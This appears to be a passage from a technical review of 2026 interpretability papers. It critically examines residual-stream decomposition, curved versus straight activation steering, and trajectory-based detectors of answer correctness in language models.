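*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) divided the residual stream of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters into four parts. P is the unembedding vector of the token the model is about to predict. After removing P from every state, Guda took the few principal components with the most variance across a set of prompts (D), then the next few (S), and called the thousands of remaining directions F. With short questions as prompts, D had an effective dimension of about 4 in the instruction-tuned models and S about 10.5. P, D and S, which Guda calls the prediction interface, therefore total fewer than 20 dimensions, even in models with 8,192 coordinates.

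D and S are both perpendicular to P by construction and are ordered by variance across prompts, even though their labels suggest that D is closer to the prediction. The low dimension may also come from the prompts, which were 14 questions, each worded 16 ways by combining four two-way changes such as adding a format instruction. If each state were the sum of one vector for the question and one for each change, the states would vary in at most 13 + 4 = 17 directions, however wide the model. On open-ended prompts, D alone averaged 13.6 dimensions and reached 23.4 in one model.

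Guda also found that P lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance, averaged over depth. This is close to chance, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions lies about 87 degrees from a 12-dimensional subspace. Still, the result confirms that ranking directions by variance would not find the one that decides the next token.

The interventions are evidence against a version of claim 4 in which only the interface matters. At an early layer, Guda scrambled the coordinates of F, the part outside the interface, without changing its length. This shifted the next-token probabilities by an average KL divergence of 2.8, so F clearly affects the output. Completely randomising D shifted them by about 0.05, but F is so much larger than D that this comparison does not show which part matters more per direction.

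In the seven models without expert routing, a component that Guda had turned by about 100 degrees was back within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Later layers seemed to repair the damage to D, but the component's growth in length could have produced this result by itself. If the component lengthened by 16% per layer, as whole states did in one Llama model, it would be 55 times as long after 27 layers. A displacement that no layer corrected would then change its direction by less than 2 degrees.

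To limit such recovery, Guda also rotated the parts at about 70% of the network's depth for every generated token, using ten models and 80 story openings.

| Part rotated | Directions | First token changed | Mean position of first change | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 64.0% | 1.17 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 28.2% | 5.63 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Leading directions of F | 33–51 | 23.1% | 6.52 | 6.5% | 9.0% |

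Rotating D often turned a story into something else, such as writing advice, while rotating S usually changed only the story's content. Rotating 12 random directions had weaker effects and changed the kind of response in 1.5% of cases. But this control matches D only in the number of directions. A rotation moves a state in proportion to the length of the rotated part, and 12 random directions out of 4,096 typically hold about 0.3% of a state's squared length. D may have a larger effect partly because rotating it moves the state farther.

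In a further test, Guda rotated the directions within F that changed most from one generated token to the next (64 of them in most models). The output became incoherent in 92.3% of cases. Directions that account for little of the variance across prompts can therefore be essential for producing coherent text.

### Steering along a curve

Ordinary steering moves a state in a straight line. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with steering along a curve, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the layer-28 states for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving the state along this curve shifted the predicted answer through the days in order. Moving it in a straight line made probability jump between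 days that are not neighbours.

On an ideal ring of seven days, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the radius from the centre, where states don't clearly represent any day. To compare curved and straight steering, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities and added up how far each path's outputs strayed from it. Between weekdays, the total was 0.34 for curved steering and 0.93 for straight steering. Between ages, it was 5.21 for curved and 13.49 for straight. Averaged over four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far under straight steering as under curved steering.

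The curve has an advantage because it passes through the average states for the days in between, and those states produce the right answers. A path of straight segments through the same averages would be a fairer comparison. It would also show whether the arcs matter, which is doubtful for weekdays because Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters.

Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence by searching in the opposite direction. They chose a smooth sequence of outputs and looked within 32 principal components for hidden states that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve of real states more closely than a straight line did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the paths and 0.42 for the straight line, and for ages it was 0.47 and 0.24.

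*The Shape of Beliefs* reports a similar contrast for a continuous variable. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, then steered its last-layer state from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along a straight line, the predicted distribution was much too wide, whereas steering along the curve roughly preserved its width. Straight steering need not widen the distribution, because averaging the logarithms of two normal distributions with equal spread gives a third with the same spread. The widening therefore suggests that the model's log-probabilities depart from the normal formula, perhaps far from the mean, where there were few examples.

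Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, extended curved steering to traits such as power-seeking and report that it usually beats straight steering in two small chat models. They attribute this to curvature, which they measure as the ratio of the distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance. But they measure the first distance in the space of hidden states and the second in the compressed space of an autoencoder. If the autoencoder's decoder doubled all lengths, the ratio would be 2 even on a flat surface. Their tests on artificial spheres avoid this problem because they set the curvature themselves. In those tests, the advantage of curved steering grew with curvature.

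Learned geometry can also be wrong even when steering reaches the right endpoint. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), steering still reached the intended answer as the number of possible answers grew, but the learned geometry matched the model's behaviour along the path less and less closely. Versions that used only 64 principal components had no effect, possibly because they were trained too little.

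### Predicting correct answers from motion

Researchers have also tested, without changing any hidden states, whether a state's path through the layers can predict if an answer is right. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) ran models on questions followed by candidate answers and recorded the update h_{l+1} − h_l at every token and layer. From these updates they computed fixed measures, including speed (the length of the update), acceleration, total distance and curvature. One curvature measure is the cosine between successive updates. A higher cosine means a straighter path, although they describe it as a sharper turn.

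In Llama 3.1 8B, speed was the best of these measures. It picked the right answer more often than the model's own probabilities did on some benchmarks, but not on others. In Qwen2.5 14B, none of the measures came close to the model's own accuracy. Damirchi and colleagues then trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on the full update vectors. After training on one benchmark, the LSTM did better on others than linear probes of single-layer states, and better than the language model itself with or without worked examples. Its advantage over the probes may not come from motion, because the LSTM is also non-linear and reads every token and layer.

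*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that a hidden state's motion leaves out useful information about its position. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a linear probe of one middle-layer state chose the right answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the LSTM trained on updates. But the state also contains more information about the answer's wording than the updates do, and a probe that relies on wording may fail on other benchmarks. On unseen reasoning benchmarks, the probe's lead shrank to 0.9 points.

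The proposed detector therefore gives the LSTM two additional inputs with limited information about position. One assigns the final token's states from six layers to the nearest entry in a learned list of regions. The other keeps the directions of the states at the answer's tokens but discards their lengths. Trained on one benchmark at a time, using three language models, the detector improved accuracy on unseen reasoning benchmarks by up to 12% over the LSTM alone and up to 21% over linear probes.

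The updates already contain information about position, since a token's updates sum to its current state minus the first recorded one. An LSTM that reads every layer could therefore reconstruct most of the state. The improvement shows that a detector uses position better when given it directly.

These results show that the updates carry information about correctness, some of which transfers between benchmarks. They are weak evidence about the dynamics, because no detector here predicts the next state from the present one. The order of the layers may not matter much, since the two added views treat their six layers as an unordered set. Shuffling the updates before training the LSTM would test whether the LSTM depends on their order.

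Predicting an outcome accurately from hidden states is not evidence that the states lie near a low-dimensional manifold. For example, two Gaussian clouds in 4,096 dimensions might have variance 1 in every direction and centres 10 units apart. A linear probe can separate them almost perfectly, but neither cloud lies near a lower-dimensional set. The learned regions aren't evidence of a manifold either, because assigning each state to the nearest entry in a list would divide any cloud into regions.
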